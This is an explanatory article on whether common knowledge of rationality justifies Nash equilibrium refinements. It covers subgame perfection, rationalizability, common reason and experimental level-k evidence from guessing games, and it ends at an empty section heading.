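# Common knowledge of rationality as a basis for equilibrium refinements

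## Nash equilibrium, its refinements and what would justify them

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. Its best-known concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy, which John Nash introduced in 1950. Many games have several Nash equilibria, some of which look absurd, so from the 1960s onwards game theorists proposed stricter tests, called refinements, to rule some out. They often defended these tests by appealing to common knowledge of rationality, which means that the players are rational, they all know this, they all know that they all know it, and so on without end. Whether this assumption supports the tests depends partly on logic and partly on how people think.

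### Games, best replies and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan for what to do in every situation in which the player might have to move. Payoffs are numbers that represent how much a player likes each outcome, scaled so that a player facing uncertainty prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average payoff.

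Consider a firm, the entrant, deciding whether to enter a market where another firm, the incumbent, has a monopoly. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can fight with ruinously low prices, and both firms get −1, or share the market, and both get 1. The incumbent moves only after seeing the entrant enter, but its plan can be written down in advance, so the game fits into a table, with the entrant's payoff first in each cell.

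| | Incumbent's plan: fight if the entrant enters | Incumbent's plan: share if the entrant enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Entrant enters** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given choice by the opponents. The entrant's best reply is to enter if the incumbent will share, since 1 beats 0, and to stay out if the incumbent will fight. For the incumbent, planning to share is never worse than planning to fight and is better if the entrant enters, so fighting is called weakly dominated. A strictly dominated strategy is worse than some alternative whatever the others do. No strategy in the table is strictly dominated, but if the entrant could also pay a fee of 1 and then stay out, that option would be strictly dominated by staying out for free.

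The game has two Nash equilibria in which neither firm randomizes. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent shares. In the other, the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight. The second is an equilibrium because each plan is a best reply to the other. The entrant would lose 1 by entering, and the incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight because it never has to do so.

Players may also use mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to the available choices. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium when these are allowed. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, report that game theorists increasingly prefer to read a mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty about what someone will do, rather than as deliberate randomization. In the entry game, an entrant that puts probability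 *p* on a fight expects (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* from entering. Staying out is therefore a best reply whenever *p* is at least one half, and each such *p* gives an equilibrium in which the entrant stays out.

*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) reconstructs Nash's own argument for expecting players to be in a Nash equilibrium. The argument assumes that there is exactly one rational prediction of how a game will be played, and that the players can work it out and use it. This prediction must be a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some player who knew it would do better by departing from it. The weak point is the premise that the prediction is unique. The argument doesn't help in choosing between two equilibria, and it gives no reason to think that every equilibrium is a reasonable prediction.

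### Threats that nobody would carry out

The second equilibrium of the entry game seems unreasonable because it depends on a threat to fight that the incumbent would not carry out. If the entrant did enter, the incumbent would get −1 from fighting and 1 from sharing, so it would share. An entrant that sees this will enter.

Reinhard Selten drew attention to this kind of case in 1965. Hillas and Kohlberg observe that two players can hold irrational expectations, each of which makes the other player look rational. The entrant wrongly expects a fight, which makes staying out look sensible. Because the entrant stays out, the incumbent never has to fight, so its plan to fight looks sensible too. A plan passes Nash's test if it is a best response when everyone else follows the equilibrium, even if it prescribes something irrational for situations that never arise.

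Selten's remedy was subgame perfection. A subgame is a part of the game that forms a game in its own right, such as the incumbent's decision after an entry. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the equilibrium never reaches. In the subgame after entry, only the incumbent moves and its one best choice is to share, so "enter, share" is subgame perfect but "stay out, fight" is not. When players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, subgame perfect equilibria can be found by backward induction, which solves the last decisions first, replaces each with its result, and works back to the start.

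Subgame perfection stops ruling out the empty threat if the game is changed slightly. Suppose the entrant can enter by either of two routes, with identical payoffs, and the incumbent sees the entry but not the route. The incumbent's decision no longer starts a subgame, because the incumbent cannot tell which of two points in the game it has reached. The only subgame left is the whole game, so the equilibrium that relies on the empty threat is subgame perfect again. van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, uses a case of this form to explain why theorists went beyond subgame perfection.

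### The refinement programme

In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten called his earlier use of the word "perfect" premature and renamed the old concept "subgame perfect". His new test, which later writers call trembling-hand perfection, lets every player make mistakes with small probabilities and selects the equilibria that are limits of sensible play as the mistakes vanish. Suppose the entrant in the entry game plans to stay out but enters by accident with probability ε. Planning to fight is then worth 2(1 − ε) − ε = 2 − 3ε to the incumbent, and planning to share is worth 2(1 − ε) + ε = 2 − ε, so sharing is better however small ε is. The same method works in the version with two routes. In *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, Govindan and Wilson add that such perturbations have the further advantage of excluding weakly dominated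 strategies.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, wanted every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. A player who does not know exactly where in the game they are can only optimize against some belief about it, so the concept pairs strategies with beliefs for every decision point, including points that the equilibrium never reaches (off-path beliefs). The beliefs must fit the strategies, in the sense that they are limits of the beliefs a player would compute if every move had some positive probability. With two hidden routes of entry, sharing is better for the incumbent whatever it believes about which one the entrant took, since sharing gives it a payoff of 1 and fighting gives −1 in either case.

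In 1986 Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens thought it too much to ask that a theory of rationality specify a unique choice in every contingency, and proposed "stable" sets of equilibria in place of single ones. Their work also made room for forward induction, in which players explain an opponent's unexpected move as a deliberate, rational choice where possible and predict later moves from that. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, backward induction makes sense if surprising moves are slips, because a slip gives no information about what the player will do next, while forward induction makes sense if they are attempts to influence the opponent.

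Game theorists proposed many refinements without agreeing on what a refinement was for. Selten wanted to rule out equilibria that prescribe bad choices in parts of the game that play never reaches. Roger Myerson, who proposed a stricter version of Selten's 1975 concept, wanted to remove equilibria that conflict with intuition. Hillas and Kohlberg thought a refinement should test whether an equilibrium is self-enforcing, meaning that rational players who expect it have no reason to depart from it, and they showed that this test can conflict with intuition. Suppose two players each get 10 if both choose the first option, 1 if both choose the second, and 0 if they differ. Both choosing the second option is a poor result, but a player who expects the other to choose it does best by choosing it too. Hillas and Kohlberg considered this a problem of equilibrium selection, the choice among self-enforcing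 equilibria, which a refinement should not try to solve.

### Rationality and beliefs about beliefs

Epistemic game theory studies what players believe about each other and how those beliefs bear on their choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), it emerged as a research programme in the 1980s in response to the refinement programme, whose concepts often rested on intuitive judgments about rational play. Advocates of epistemic game theory wanted to state those judgments as explicit assumptions and derive the consequences. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently published the concept of rationalizability, which starts from the players' rationality and their beliefs about it without presupposing an equilibrium. Making assumptions explicit sometimes undermined accepted views. For example, Dekel and Siniscalchi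 (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, recall that theorists had long regarded backward induction as an obvious consequence of common knowledge of rationality, until formal analysis exposed flaws in the reasoning.

In this literature, a player is rational if it chooses a strategy that maximizes its expected payoff given its beliefs about what the others will do. Those beliefs do not have to be correct, so an entrant can rationally stay out because it is convinced the incumbent will fight, or enter because it is convinced the incumbent will not. To get sharper predictions, theorists have to restrict these beliefs, and they usually do so by assuming that each player expects the others to be rational too.

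A player's first-order belief is about what the opponent will do. The second-order belief is a joint belief about what the opponent will do and what the opponent believes, the third-order belief adds the opponent's second-order belief, and the infinite sequence is the player's hierarchy of beliefs. An example adapted from Dekel and Siniscalchi shows why the second-order belief must be joint. Ann and Bob each go to the café or the park and want only to meet. Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to go to either place, and equally likely to expect her at either. She thinks he is rational if she believes he will go wherever he expects her, but irrational if she believes he will go to the café exactly when he expects her in the park. Her separate beliefs about his choice and his expectation are the same in both cases, so only her joint belief distinguishes them.

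Let R be the statement that every player is rational, and let B(R) be the statement that every player believes R with probability 1. Common belief in rationality means that B(R), B(B(R)), B(B(B(R))) and all further statements of this form are true. It does not imply R, because every player can believe R when it is false, so theorists who want to predict behaviour add rationality as a separate assumption.

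Common knowledge is stronger than common belief because it also requires that the beliefs be true and that nothing the players might learn could overturn them. It differs from shared knowledge, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) shows. Every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late while supposing that nobody else does. Once a student says so aloud, they all know that they all know, and so on. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, and the game theorist Robert Aumann independently defined it in 1976. The difference between belief and knowledge matters when a player makes a move that a rational player would never make. Someone who only believed the opponent to be rational can change their mind, but someone who knew it, in this strong sense, has no consistent way to react.

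### What a sound basis would have to be

Whether common knowledge of rationality is a sound basis for refinements involves three questions: whether the assumption implies the refinement, whether the prediction still holds when the assumption fails slightly, and whether people satisfy the assumption. The answers can differ, and evidence on one question is often irrelevant to the others.

Common belief in rationality does not rule out the empty threat in the entry game. In one equilibrium, the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight. If each firm is certain of the other's plan, each plan maximizes expected payoff, so both firms are rational as defined above, and they can believe this of each other at every level. Ruling out the threat requires a stronger notion of rationality, under which the incumbent must also be ready to choose well if entry takes place. Once the entrant believes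 that the incumbent is rational in this stronger sense, it enters, and no endless hierarchy of beliefs is needed. Longer games need more layers of belief, and they also raise the question of what to believe about a player whose earlier moves were already surprising.

Robustness is a matter of degree. Suppose the entrant thinks there is a probability *q* that the incumbent is a firm that fights whatever the cost. Entering is worth (1 − *q*) − *q*, so the prediction of entry holds until *q* reaches one half. If a price war costs the entrant 9 instead of 1, entering is worth (1 − *q*) − 9*q*, and the prediction holds only until *q* reaches one tenth. Subgame perfection predicts entry in both cases because it assumes the entrant has no such doubt. A theorist who relies on it in practice needs to know how large the doubts are and how much a player would lose by being wrong.

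Whether players have common knowledge of rationality is an empirical question, and their observed play is only indirect evidence about it. Incumbents might share the market because they have lived through price wars, and entrants might enter because they have seen incumbents share, without anyone reasoning about anyone else's rationality. Nash described equilibrium as something that large populations of players might reach through experience. Conversely, a laboratory subject who departs from backward induction may reason badly, or may reason well but doubt that the opponent does.

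How much the empirical question matters depends on whether a solution concept is used to recommend actions to rational players or to predict what actual players will do. Bonanno's chapter *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* deals with rational and intelligent players who know the game and each other's preferences, and leaves "ordinary" human beings to behavioural game theory. Experiments in which people depart from the solution concept do not refute a theory of such ideal players. Advice to a real entrant facing a real incumbent involves both uses, because the adviser can insist that the client be rational but still has to forecast an opponent who may not be.

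Van Damme's 1991 survey quotes Aumann's view that a solution concept should be judged more by how well it explains social processes than by how plausible its definition is. An economist who takes that view can use subgame perfection to study monopolies and bargaining without claiming that common knowledge of rationality implies it. But the case for the refinement then depends on how accurate its predictions are in each game, and the economist can no longer excuse its failures by appealing to rationality.

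## What common belief in rationality implies on its own

Common belief in rationality does not exclude the empty threat in the entry game, but it does exclude strategies in other games. Players who are rational and have common belief in rationality may choose any strategy that survives the repeated removal of strictly dominated strategies, but no other. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, arrived at versions of this result. Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, then proved it in a model that includes the players' whole hierarchies of beliefs.

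### Removing strategies round by round

Suppose Ann chooses a row and Bob chooses a column, neither seeing the other's choice. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |

Whatever Ann does, Bob gets 1 more from C than from R, so he will not play R if he is rational. Ann has a reason to play D only if she gives R a probability of at least one fifth, since otherwise M does better. If she believes that Bob is rational, she gives R a probability of zero, and M then gives her 2 against either remaining column, while D gives her 1.

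For Bob, C does as well as L only if he gives D a probability of at least one quarter. He cannot do so if he believes that Ann is rational and that she believes he is rational, so he plays L. With R eliminated, M does as well as U for Ann only if she gives C a probability of at least one third. She gives C probability zero if she believes that Bob has reasoned this far, so she plays U.

| Strategy removed | Better alternative | What the removal assumes | Order of rationality |
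|---|---|---|---|
| R | C | Bob is rational | Bob's first |
| D | M | Ann is rational and believes that Bob is rational | Ann's second |
| C | L | Bob is rational, believes that Ann is rational, and believes that she believes that he is | Bob's third |
| M | U | Ann is rational and believes that Bob meets all the conditions in the row above | Ann's fourth |

To predict U and L, then, a theorist needs only four steps from Ann and three from Bob, not an infinite hierarchy. Tan and Werlang proved in general that *m* steps justify exactly *m* rounds of removal. A player whose order of rationality is *m* chooses a strategy that survives *m* rounds, and every strategy that survives *m* rounds is a best reply to beliefs that such a player could hold.

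Ann's M illustrates the "no more". She can play M because she expects Bob to play C. She thinks he will play C because he expects her to play D, and that he expects D because he thinks she expects R. Ann is then rational, believes that Bob is rational, and believes that he believes she is rational. Only the fourth step fails, because no belief about Ann would make R rational for Bob. Ann may therefore play M if she is of order three.

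The removals stop after finitely many rounds when each player has finitely many strategies, but they may continue forever in games with a continuous range of choices. Bernheim proved that players whose beliefs are consistent for enough levels still choose something close to a rationalizable strategy, but he doubted that people check enough levels for this to be very useful in practice.

He also found that players can reach the same strategies without any beliefs about rationality. Suppose Ann and Bob play repeatedly, and each chooses the best reply to the other's last move. If they start at D and R, they move to D and C, then to M and C, then to M and L, and finally to U and L, where they stay.

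### The two directions of the proof

The proof relies on the fact that a strategy is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best reply to any belief. The dominating strategy may be mixed. Suppose one option pays 3 or 0 depending on which of two moves the opponent makes, another pays 0 or 3, and a safe option always pays 1. Neither risky option dominates the safe one, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected payoff of 1.5 whatever the opponent does. The safe option is also not a best reply to any belief, because at least one risky option always has an expected payoff of 1.5 or more.

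Under rationality and common belief in rationality, players cannot choose a strategy that the procedure has removed. A rational player chooses a best reply to some belief, so the choice survives the first round. A player who also believes that the others are rational gives positive probability only to strategies that survive the first round. That player's choice is a best reply to such a belief, so it also survives the second round. Each further layer of belief adds one more round, so under common belief the choice survives every round.

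Common belief in rationality excludes only the strategies removed in this way. When the removals stop, every remaining strategy is a best reply to some belief about the remaining strategies, since otherwise it would have been removed too. For each remaining strategy, we can then imagine a character who plays it, holds the belief that supports it, and thinks that the opponents are the characters who play the strategies in that belief. Each character is rational and expects to meet only such characters, and so believes that the opponents are rational, that they believe the same of others, and so on at every level. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, build such beliefs with an imaginary mediator, who picks a combination of surviving strategies and privately recommends to each player their part in it. The players may disagree about how the mediator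 picks, as long as each has a belief about the other recommendations that makes it worthwhile to follow their own.

Bernheim's example of such beliefs is a game in which each player has four strategies. Player A can justify playing either the first or the third by a chain of beliefs. A expects a move from B that is best for B if B expects A to play the other of these two strategies. That strategy is best for A if A expects a different move from B, which is best for B if B expects what A is actually doing. The same chain justifies B's first and third strategies, so all four are rationalizable, although in the game's only Nash equilibrium both players choose their second. The players' fourth strategies are not rationalizable, because B would not choose the fourth under any belief, and A would choose it only if B might.

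With three or more players, the result also depends on whether a player may think that the others' choices are correlated. In an example by Brandenburger and Dekel, Player 1 chooses Up or Down, Player 2 chooses Left or Right, and Player 3 in effect chooses one of three bets. The first wins 1 if Player 1 chooses Up, the second wins 1 if Player 1 chooses Down, and the third wins 0.7 if the others choose either Up and Left or Down and Right. If Player 3 thinks these two combinations are equally likely and no others are possible, the third bet has an expected payoff of 0.7 and the other two have 0.5 each. But if Player 3 treats the two choices as independent, the third bet is never the best one. Players 1 and 2 then have no reason to expect it, and if Player 3 doesn't choose it, Up and Left strictly dominate the alternatives, so the game has only one rationalizable outcome.

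Bernheim and Pearce required a player's beliefs about different opponents' choices to be independent, which Bernheim defended on the ground that players who choose separately cannot affect each other. Tan and Werlang treat independence as an extra assumption about beliefs. Rationality doesn't entail it, since Player 3 may suspect that the other two have seen the same news. The theorem about strict dominance therefore allows correlated beliefs, and the sets that Bernheim and Pearce defined can be smaller than the ones it gives when there are more than two players.

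### Games in which the assumption selects nothing

Suppose Ann and Bob are again choosing between the café and the park, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Each place is the best choice for someone who expects to find the other there. No strategy is strictly dominated, so the procedure removes nothing, and common belief in rationality allows all four combinations, including the two in which they miss each other. Ann may go to the café because she is sure Bob will, while Bob goes to the park because he is sure Ann will. Both choices are rational given these mistaken beliefs. Each also believes that the other is rational and expects to meet, and that the other believes the same in return.

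Making the café better does not rule out going to the park. In Hillas and Kohlberg's example, where meeting at the café has a payoff of 10 and meeting at the park has a payoff of 1, a player who is at least ten-elevenths sure that the other will go to the park still does best to go there.

Bernheim takes a more extreme case from Mark Machina. Two players each name a positive integer, and the one who names the lower number wins 1 from the other. The only sensible choice is 1, yet every positive integer is rationalizable. A player can name 50 because they expect the opponent to name 51, who would name 51 if they expected 52, and so on. The chain never reaches an irrational choice, because there is always a higher number. Bernheim called the multiplicity of rationalizable strategies a "severe problem" for a theory meant to make predictions.

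Common belief in rationality, as defined here, can never rule out a Nash equilibrium. Every strategy that a player uses in a Nash equilibrium is rationalizable, because the player can justify it by believing that everyone plays the equilibrium and expects everyone else to. Deriving a refinement therefore requires a further assumption, such as that players are cautious or that they hold particular beliefs after a surprising move.

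### The case for the assumption

Dekel and Siniscalchi compare common belief in rationality to perfect competition, a benchmark that economists find useful but do not take as a description of real markets. Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, make the same comparison and add one to the frictionless surfaces of theoretical mechanics. But theorists could idealize players in many ways, and it is fair to ask why they should prefer this one.

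One reason not to stop at a finite level of belief in rationality is that players who see the same game can replicate each other's reasoning. A theorist concludes that Bob will not play R from Bob's payoffs and his rationality. Ann knows his payoffs, so if she takes him to be rational, she can draw the same conclusion. Bob can work out that she will, and Ann can work out that he can. The reasoning stops only if one player thinks the other can't take a step that the first has just taken. People often have good grounds to think this of a real opponent, but it would be odd to think it of someone whom the theory describes as no less rational.

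One can also reasonably want a theory of rational play to remain true once the players know it, and to include everything that follows from their knowing it. Suppose the theory is only that Ann and Bob are rational. This excludes just R. If Ann learns this theory, she will avoid D, which the theory had allowed. If the theorist then adds her belief to the theory and Bob learns the new version, he will give up C. The revisions end only when learning the theory no longer changes either player's choice, which happens here at U and L. Nash's argument for equilibrium, as van Damme reconstructs it, uses the same idea but also assumes that there is exactly one rational prediction. Without that assumption, it leads only to the rationalizable strategies, which Bernheim showed to be the largest set that consists of exactly the best replies to beliefs about the set itself.

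Ann can predict Bob's choice by replicating his reasoning, but she doesn't control it by changing her own. This matters in the Prisoners' Dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some have argued that two equally rational players in identical positions must choose alike, so each should cooperate, knowing the other will do the same. Dekel and Gul reply in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that this confuses a conclusion of the analysis with an assumption that a player may use while choosing. It may follow from the analysis that both players act alike, by defecting, but not that if one cooperated, the other would too.

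Ken Binmore raised a different difficulty in the 1980s. He represented each player as a Turing machine, an idealized computer, that tries to simulate the other machines before it chooses. Each simulation must include a simulation of the first machine, which leads to an infinite regress, and Binmore concluded that "perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal". The regress is a problem for players who must work out everything the other will think. It matters less for the repeated removal of dominated strategies, because a player can exclude R without knowing what Ann will do, then exclude D knowing only that R is out, and finish Ann and Bob's game in four steps.

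### Whether a player needs a hierarchy of beliefs

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, objected to the search for solution concepts. They held that probabilities are a person's own degrees of belief, and that a player faces the same kind of problem as anyone else deciding under uncertainty. The player should form an opinion about what the opponent will do and maximize expected payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their claim that in a game played once, a player's other opinions are irrelevant and the analyst can remove them by "integrating them out of the joint opinion". If Ann thinks L and C equally likely, her expected payoff is 2 from M, 1.5 from U and 1 from D, so she should play M whatever she thinks about Bob's view of her. Kadane and Larkey also thought that the pursuit of solution concepts had made game theorists lose sight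 of the difference between advising players and predicting what they do.

This is right about Ann's final calculation, and theorists who study hierarchies of beliefs accept it. Tan and Werlang remark that only a player's belief about the others' strategies enters the expected payoff. Higher-level beliefs matter because they restrict what that belief can reasonably be. If Ann thinks C is as likely as L, she must be able to explain why Bob would play C, and she cannot do so if she believes that he is rational, that he believes she is rational, and so on for enough steps.

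John Harsanyi made this the main point of his reply, *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He thought that rejecting solution concepts threw away the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that even when players do not expect complete rationality from each other, game theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

How useful this information is depends on the game. In Ann and Bob's game with three rows and columns, it determines what both players will do, and a player who ignored it would be wasting evidence. In the game of the café and the park, it doesn't rule out either choice, so Ann has to rely on habit, past meetings or a guess about Bob's tastes, much as Kadane and Larkey recommend. Harsanyi's reply also doesn't establish that a player ever has this information. If Ann doubts Bob's rationality, that doubt is part of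 her evidence too and should affect the probabilities she assigns to his choices.

### How common beliefs could arise

No one can go through infinitely many beliefs about beliefs one at a time, so common belief in rationality needs an account of how finite people could come to hold it. Cubitt and Sugden develop one from the work of David Lewis. They suppose that the players share a mode of reasoning, called common reason, made up of axioms and rules of inference. Each player is aware of what follows from it and accepts those conclusions. One of its rules leads from any conclusion to the further conclusion that each player has reason to believe it.

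These conditions are enough to generate the hierarchy. Suppose that "Bob will not play R" follows from common reason. Then Ann and Bob both accept it. By the last rule, "Ann has reason to believe that Bob will not play R" also follows from common reason, so Bob accepts that too. Applying the rule again to this new conclusion gives Ann reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe that she has reason to believe it, and so on for any number of steps. This gives the players reasons for beliefs, but someone too tired or careless to draw the conclusions will lack the beliefs themselves. The account therefore explains why common belief is possible for finite people, but not how often they have it.

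Cubitt and Sugden use this account to explain some puzzles in the standard approach, which comes from a model Robert Aumann published in 1987. Aumann's model contains a set of possible states of the world. Each state specifies what every player does and knows, and in every state each player maximizes expected payoff. A strategy therefore occurs either in some state or in none. Such a model exists for every finite game. The puzzles arise when Cubitt and Sugden add a requirement of caution, under which a player gives positive probability to every strategy that would be rational for an opponent and zero probability to every other strategy. They also require players to treat the others' choices as independent.

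In one of their examples, two drivers approach each other on a road whose middle lane is for overtaking in both directions. Each gets 1 unless both pull out to overtake, in which case both get 0. In every cautious model of this game, one driver sometimes pulls out and the other never does, although nothing in the game distinguishes them.

In another example, Player 1 in effect chooses between a certain payoff of 0 and an option that pays 2 if Player 2 goes right and −1 if he goes left. In every cautious model, Player 1 always takes the certain payoff, which is optimal only if she thinks left is at least two-thirds likely. But Player 2 knows that she will take it and gets 0 whether he goes left or right, so he could choose either. Nothing the players know about each other's rationality gives Player 1 a reason to expect him to favour left.

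Their third example has no cautious model at all. Tom, Dick and Harry are staying at an isolated hotel, where each can eat in the restaurant or in his room. Tom wants to avoid Dick, Dick wants to avoid Harry, and Harry wants to avoid Tom, but none of them otherwise minds where he eats. If Tom might rationally eat in the restaurant, a cautious Harry stays in his room, so Dick can safely go to the restaurant, so a cautious Tom stays in his room, which contradicts the assumption. If Tom will certainly stay in his room, Harry can go to the restaurant, so Dick stays away, so Tom could go to the restaurant, which is again a contradiction.

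Cubitt and Sugden trace all three puzzles to the demand that every strategy be either playable or unplayable. Players may instead be unable to establish whether a strategy is permissible. Cubitt and Sugden prove that common reason is free of contradiction for any coherent standard of rational choice, including the cautious one, provided that the reasoning may leave some strategies undecided. The two drivers can then establish that staying in lane is permissible but can establish nothing about pulling out, which removes the unexplained difference between them. Where common reason settles the status of every strategy, the cautious version of Aumann's model gives the same answer.

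The puzzles do not affect the theorem about strict dominance, which does not assume caution. Cubitt and Sugden acknowledge that other theorists have avoided some of the puzzles, for example by replacing common knowledge with something slightly weaker. But getting from common belief in rationality to a refinement requires an addition like caution, and the hotel example shows how little may follow from adding it. The three guests can establish that each of them may eat in his room, but not whether any of them may eat in the restaurant, and Cubitt and Sugden prove that no further axioms or rules could settle this without contradiction.

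## How many steps of reasoning people's choices show

In Ann and Bob's three-by-three game, Ann needs four steps of reasoning and Bob needs three. Since the early 1990s, experimenters have estimated how many steps people take by giving them games in which an extra step leads to a different choice.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the best-known of these games, each player names a number from 0 to 100. The player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize, and players who tie share it. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0, because otherwise whoever names the highest number would have a better chance of winning with a lower one.

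Players can also arrive at 0 by removing guesses round by round. The average cannot be more than 100, so the target cannot be more than 66.7. A guess of 80 never does better than a guess of 66.7 and sometimes does worse. It is only weakly dominated, because both guesses lose whenever someone else is closer. The argument therefore assumes that players avoid even weakly dominated guesses. If nobody guesses more than 66.7, the target cannot be more than 44.4, and a player who expects this will not guess more than 44.4. The next limits are 29.6 and 19.8, and they reach 0 only after infinitely many rounds, so here the prediction depends on the whole hierarchy of beliefs.

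Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, proposed that people's reasoning starts from a level-0 player, who names a number at random or one that stands out, so the average guess at this level is about 50. A level-1 player expects that average and names two-thirds of it, a level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so on. This is the level-k model, in which level 0 follows a simple rule and each higher level best-responds to the level just below.

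| Number of steps | Highest guess left after this many rounds of removal | Guess of a player at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 9.9 |

A player's level is not the same as their order of rationality. A level-2 player guesses 22, which survives three rounds of removal and is eliminated in the fourth, so the guess is consistent with an order of rationality of three. In this game, a level-k player's guess survives exactly k + 1 rounds, because the levels start from 50 and the removals start from 100.

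A level-2 player who guesses 22 is rational and believes that the others are rational, since she expects them to give the best reply to an average of 50. But she thinks they expect everyone else to guess at random, so she does not believe that they believe in anyone's rationality. Her order of rationality is therefore two, not three. Another player who guesses 22 might have order three, so a single guess gives only an upper limit on a player's order.

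### What people guess

Nagel ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 students at the University of Bonn, for a prize of 20 marks, or about $13. In the first round, the 67 students trying to guess two-thirds of the average guessed 36.7 on average, and none guessed 0. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33.3 or 22.2, which correspond to one and two steps of reasoning, and no more than 10% reflected three or more steps. About 10% were above 67. The best guess was about 25, so a student who had followed the theory and guessed 0 would have lost.

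Other groups played for half of the average or for four-thirds of it. With four-thirds, no guess is dominated, and everyone naming 100 is an equilibrium, so a player who starts from 100 has no reason to move. A player who starts from 50 should name 66.7 at the first step of reasoning and 88.9 at the second. The guesses clustered around these steps, and only 10% of the students chose 99, 100 or 1. Most students were apparently replying to a guess about the average, and perhaps then to that reply, rather than removing dominated guesses. Such reasoning requires much less than common belief in rationality.

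The same groups played four rounds and learned the results after each. In the sessions where the target was two-thirds of the average, each group's median guess fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the last. Nagel found that the most common guess was still about two steps below the previous round's average. That average had fallen, and players adjusted according to whether their last guess had been too high or too low. A group can thus get close to equilibrium without its members reasoning more deeply.

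*One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) examined whether people do better with more time, money or training by comparing laboratory sessions with contests in three publications, whose readers had one or two weeks to reply. The Financial Times offered two airline tickets from London to New York or Chicago, and the others offered the equivalent of $600 to $800.

| Publication | Entries | Average guess | Winning guess |
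|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times (UK) | 1,476 | 18.91 | 13 |
| Expansión (Spain) | 3,696 | 25.47 | 16.99 |
| Spektrum der Wissenschaft (Germany) | 2,728 | 22.08 | 14.7 |

The most popular numbers were again near 33 and 22, together with the equilibrium, which about 13% of readers chose. (The equilibrium was 1 in Expansión, which did not allow 0.) In the entrants' written comments, the researchers found nobody who stopped at exactly four steps. People took one, two or perhaps three steps, or else reasoned all the way to the equilibrium.

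Time and training both seem to matter. None of the students in Nagel's Bonn sessions chose 0, but about 7% of Spanish undergraduates chose the equilibrium when they could take the problem home for a week. Between 20% and 40% chose it in groups of economists, game theorists and students on a game theory course. These comparisons are rough, because newspaper readers chose to enter and the researchers could not control whom the readers talked to. The Financial Times also explained the rules with an example in which 20 won, which may have lowered guesses.

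Twenty-one readers who entered the German contest said they had first tried the game out on other people. Half of them guessed a number between 12 and 17, the range that contained all three winning guesses, compared with 14% of all entrants to that contest.

The laboratory result has held up. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had 72 students at the University of Virginia play the two-thirds game. The students' average first suggestion was 36.56, compared with 36.73 in Bonn three decades earlier.

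### Estimating the mixture of levels

In the level-k model, a level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1, which is an odd belief about a large group. In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed the cognitive hierarchy model, a variant in which each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. They assumed that players' levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the average level determines the proportion of players at each level. An average of about 1.5 fitted the data from many games.

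With that average, there are three level-1 players for every two level-0 players. A level-2 player in the guessing game therefore expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7, instead of the 22.2 in the simpler model. So a guess of 27 suggests a level-2 player in this model, but lies almost midway between the level-1 and level-2 guesses in the simpler one.

Studies of other games also put most people at low levels of reasoning. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson gave people games in table form, in which each player chose one of three strategies. Nagel reports that in their 1994 study, people either took one or two steps of reasoning or played a Nash equilibrium strategy. In their 1995 study of twelve games, Stahl and Wilson could assign 35 of 48 people to a type that stayed the same across the games, although by a fairly lenient standard, according to Zhao's *Essays on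 Strategic Sophistication* (2021).

In a 2006 study by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford, 88 people played sixteen two-person guessing games. The limits and targets varied between games, so each type of reasoning predicted a distinct series of exact guesses. Forty-three people matched one type's guesses exactly in at least seven games. Of these, twenty were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, while eight played the equilibrium. A person is unlikely to match so many precise numbers by accident, so this is better evidence of levels than a cluster of guesses around 33. The other 45 people are harder to classify.

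### Ring games

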